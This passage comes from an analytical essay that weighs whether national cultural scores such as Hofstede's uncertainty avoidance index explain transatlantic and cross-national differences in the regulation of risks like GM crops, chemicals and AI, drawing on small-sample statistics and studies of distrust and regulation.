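The average score was very close to zero, although EU members' average UAI is well above that of the United States. The later shift towards Europe was also small. On the measure that gives more weight to confident judgments, it was equivalent to 3% of the risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

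The method has weaknesses that make it more likely to find no difference. For 12 of the 33 risks in the first row, Hammitt and colleagues found no information about regulation on either side and recorded a tie. They also counted a slightly stricter rule as much as a far stricter one, and a minor risk as much as a major one. Europe could therefore be much stricter on a few important risks without the average showing it.

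These results conflict with the general shift towards European strictness that Vogel describes in *The Politics of Precaution*. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, attribute the disagreement mainly to how each side chose its cases. Only 5% of the random sample showed a full reversal from stricter American to stricter European rules. In the group's own case studies, Europe became more precautionary about GM food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more precautionary about mad cow disease, fine particle pollution, tobacco and terrorism.

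Some reviewers objected that this approach focuses on details and misses the overall pattern, because Europeans increasingly see precaution as part of their identity. Wiener and colleagues replied that political rhetoric is not evidence of what governments do. They trace the differences to particular crises and to the people and institutions involved in each decision. Like Vogel, they reject the idea that fixed national cultures of risk determine regulation.

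This evidence is consistent with a narrower claim, that American and EU law treat scientific uncertainty differently. Leonelli (2022), in *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks*, compares how they do so for pesticides and GM crops. The American approach generally requires conclusive proof that a product can cause harm, and treats remaining doubts as merely theoretical. The EU approach lets regulators act on those doubts and aim for a higher level of protection. Leonelli argues that neither is neutral, because the American approach also rests on a value judgment, that protection should be worth its cost.

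The random sample cannot test this, because its single average combines well-understood dangers with uncertain ones. Splitting the 100 risks by how much scientists knew about each would be an easy first step, but even a clear result would cover only two legal systems.

### Too few countries

Researchers usually call a correlation *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than one time in 20. A correlation has to be stronger to meet this threshold when the study covers fewer countries.

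| Independent countries | Correlation needed | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 13% |
| 57 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 2% |

The European survey on AI regulation covers ten countries, and the comparison of the UAI with GM rules covers 29. If culture accounted for a tenth of the variation in regulation, a respectable effect in social science, samples this small would usually miss it.

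Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of ten countries would find a significant correlation only about one time in eight, and that correlation would have to be above 0.63, more than twice the true value. If journals prefer significant results, the published literature will overstate the influence of culture.

Trying several scores raises the risk of a false positive. Testing the UAI and GLOBE's two scores against four technologies takes 12 tests. If the tests were independent and culture had no effect, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result.

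### Countries that are not independent

The thresholds in the table are valid only if each country is a separate piece of evidence. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give two reasons why countries are not independent. Neighbours share a climate and copy one another's ideas. Countries with common ancestors share languages, customs and institutions even when they are far apart, as Spain and its former colonies do.

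Researchers simulated 236 nations with two characteristics that had no effect on each other. Standard regressions should have reported a false relationship about 5% of the time. The rate reached 77% when neighbouring nations strongly resembled one another, and 36% when nations with related languages did. The usual remedies helped less than researchers tend to assume. For example, comparing countries only within the same continent still left a false positive rate of 35% when neighbours were strongly alike.

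If 30 countries belong to six regions of five, and half the variation in both the culture score and the law is between regions, the countries provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. The correlation needed for significance then rises from 0.36 to 0.51, but a researcher who ignores the regions will still use 0.36.

Claessens and colleagues also re-analysed 12 published correlations, accounting for how close countries were to each other in distance and language. Six became compatible with no relationship, including four of the six from studies of economic development and two of the six from studies of cultural values. Some estimates shrank by up to half. The re-analysis covered only the simplest version of each original analysis, so it does not refute the papers whose correlations became compatible with no relationship. The other four cultural values correlations remained,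 which shows that accounting for closeness between countries does not always remove the relationship.

Studies also rarely make this correction. Of the 50 highly cited articles on cultural values that they reviewed, only 8% contained even one analysis that tried to control for non-independence. For GM crops, the explanation based on farm structure and institutions held up when the published version of Vigani and Olper's regression allowed for similarity between neighbouring countries. No one appears to have tested the UAI against technology law in this way.

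### Country averages and the people in them

Even from a secure correlation between countries, we could infer little about individual citizens. In *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little*, McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2016) cite Hofstede's own estimate that nationality accounts for only 4.2% of the variation in individuals' answers, with the rest occurring among people of the same nationality.

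That figure implies that answers from different countries overlap a great deal. For example, one country might be a standard deviation above the average country on a question, and another a standard deviation below. If answers follow a bell curve and a researcher picks one person at random from each, the person from the higher country will have the higher answer about 62 times in 100, which is close to the 50 expected by chance.

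Culture could still affect the law, because politics often depends on majorities and a small shift in the average can create one. In the same example, if 50% of people in the low country are uneasy enough to want a ban, about 66% in the high country will be.

Groups can also have characteristics that their members lack. McSweeney and colleagues give the example of a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group because its members are firmly decided. A parliament could likewise fail to pass an AI law because its parties hold strong, opposing views, and an outsider might mistake the deadlock for national tolerance of uncertainty.

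### A test of Hofstede's predictions

Hofstede claimed that his dimensions affect institutions "in predictable ways". McSweeney and colleagues tested two of his predictions about industrial conflict. Neither prediction concerns uncertainty avoidance, so the results are evidence about his general approach rather than about the UAI.

The first is that more competitive countries, those with high masculinity scores, settle labour disputes by fighting, while countries with low scores compromise. Hofstede named three examples of each, which the table lists from most to least masculine.

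| Country | Hofstede's prediction | Working days lost a year per 1,000 employees, 1996–2000 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | conflict | 91 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | conflict | 21 | 26 |
| United States | conflict | 61 | 13 |
| Denmark | compromise | 296 | 36 |
| Netherlands | compromise | 4 | 12 |
| Sweden | compromise | 9 | 34 |

Denmark lost the most days in both periods. McSweeney and colleagues then extended the comparison to 16 countries and found no association. Japan, the most masculine of the 16, had almost no strikes. The prediction that countries less accepting of unequal power have fewer disruptive conflicts also failed.

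Their main test, whether each country's exact rank matched the prediction, is harsh, because a fairly good prediction can get most ranks slightly wrong. Rank correlations, newly calculated from their figures, are a gentler test, but they do not support Hofstede's prediction either. He predicted a positive correlation between masculinity and days lost, but it is −0.31 in the first period and −0.12 in the second, and neither is significant.

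The changes over time count against the scores' predictive value as much as the rankings do. Austria's lost days per 1,000 employees rose from 1 to 80 a year and Denmark's fell from 296 to 36, while their culture scores stayed the same. Germany's and South Korea's reversals on nuclear power pose the same problem for the UAI. McSweeney and colleagues accept that national culture might still influence industrial relations, but the scores failed to predict them.

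### Distrust as a deeper cause

The best case for culture is that people's values may have shaped the courts, parties and agencies that now write the rules. Culture would then be a cause of institutions rather than a rival explanation, and it would matter a great deal even if institutions seemed to explain everything.

The strongest evidence concerns distrust rather than uncertainty avoidance. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared each country's level of distrust with the number of steps legally required to open a business and with the rigidity of its employment law. It measured distrust using answers to a World Values Survey question about whether most people can be trusted or "you need to be very careful".

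Across 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the rules on opening a business (a correlation of about 0.57). The relationship remained after controlling for income, education and population. Distrust accounted for 11% of the variation in employment law. The relationship disappeared among poor countries, partly because several formerly communist ones had high distrust but light regulation.

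Aghion and colleagues also measured public demand for regulation, the step between culture and law. In a sample of about 20 countries, distrust correlated at about 0.57 with support for government control of wages, and that support correlated at about 0.62 with the rigidity of employment law. Multiplying the two gives about 0.36, close to the 0.33 they found directly between distrust and employment law. The match is only suggestive because the samples differ, but there is no comparable evidence in research on the UAI and technology.

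The link also held among people in the same country, so differences between nations cannot have produced it. Among more than 73,000 respondents, those who distrusted others were more likely to think competition is harmful and to want government to take more responsibility. The differences were small, between 0.1 and 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Aghion and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which families decide whether to raise their children to be considerate towards strangers. Inconsiderate people who start businesses harm others, for example by polluting. If voters expect many such businesses, they choose heavy regulation because they consider uncontrolled pollution worse than the bribes officials are likely to demand. The model offers an explanation for Hofstede's puzzling finding that people who distrust their government still want it to make decisions for them.

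This relationship may not carry over to new technology. Aghion and colleagues studied general rules such as business permits and employment law, not rules on GM crops, reactors, embryos or AI. Denmark is one of the most trusting countries in their data, yet its GM rules are among the strictest in the EU. Some UAI results may also reflect distrust, since distrust and UAI both tend to be low in Nordic countries and high in Mediterranean ones.

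### Why controlling for institutions can mislead

Suppose culture affects the law only by shaping institutions. If culture correlates with institutions at 0.6, and institutions correlate with strict law at 0.7, culture will correlate with strict law at 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. A researcher who holds institutions constant will find that culture's effect falls to zero, and may wrongly conclude that culture never mattered.

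Now suppose that institutions came first and shaped both people's values and the law, with the same correlations of 0.6 and 0.7. Culture would again correlate with strict law at 0.42, and that correlation would again vanish when the researcher held institutions constant, but this time culture would have had no influence on the law. The data would look the same in both cases, so a regression on a single year's figures cannot distinguish them.

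Instrumental variables, which Martin used in the chemicals study, could in principle distinguish the two cases. Aghion and colleagues considered using the origins of each country's legal system as an instrument, since these influence regulation today, but rejected it because Europeans brought their beliefs to the colonies along with their laws. Religion has a similar flaw, since it could affect both trust and law.

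### From institutions back to values

Aghion and colleagues used the collapse of communism, when governments abruptly gave up much of their control over the economy, to study whether regulation also shapes attitudes. They compared how attitudes changed between about 1990 and 2000 in formerly communist countries and in other, mostly rich countries.

Distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more in the formerly communist countries than elsewhere, and willingness to justify bribery by about eight points more. General distrust of other people rose only slightly more, and not significantly so. However, general distrust among people aged 16 to 24, relative to people over 65, rose by about six points more in the formerly communist countries than elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues read this as evidence that a change of economic system altered what families taught their children.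 They tried to control for the unemployment and falling incomes of the same decade, but other explanations remain possible because the evidence comes from a single upheaval.

If values can change this much in ten years, a correlation between today's attitudes and today's laws may partly reflect the laws' effect on attitudes. Their model allows for causation in both directions at once. Distrust leads to regulation, regulation discourages trust, and a country can remain either trusting and lightly regulated or distrustful and heavily regulated. In the second case, the question of whether culture or institutions came first may have no useful answer.

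We can still look at cases where institutions changed quickly and values had little time to follow. The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 had to adopt its law on GM crops, whether their UAI was 51, like Slovakia's, or 93, like Poland's. Britain applied the EU's strict GM rules as a member, left in 2020, and in 2023 passed an act to free many gene-edited plants in England from those rules. It also stayed outside the AI Act. Britons' attitudes to uncertainty would have had to change remarkably fast to explain this, and nothing in the surveys suggests that they did.
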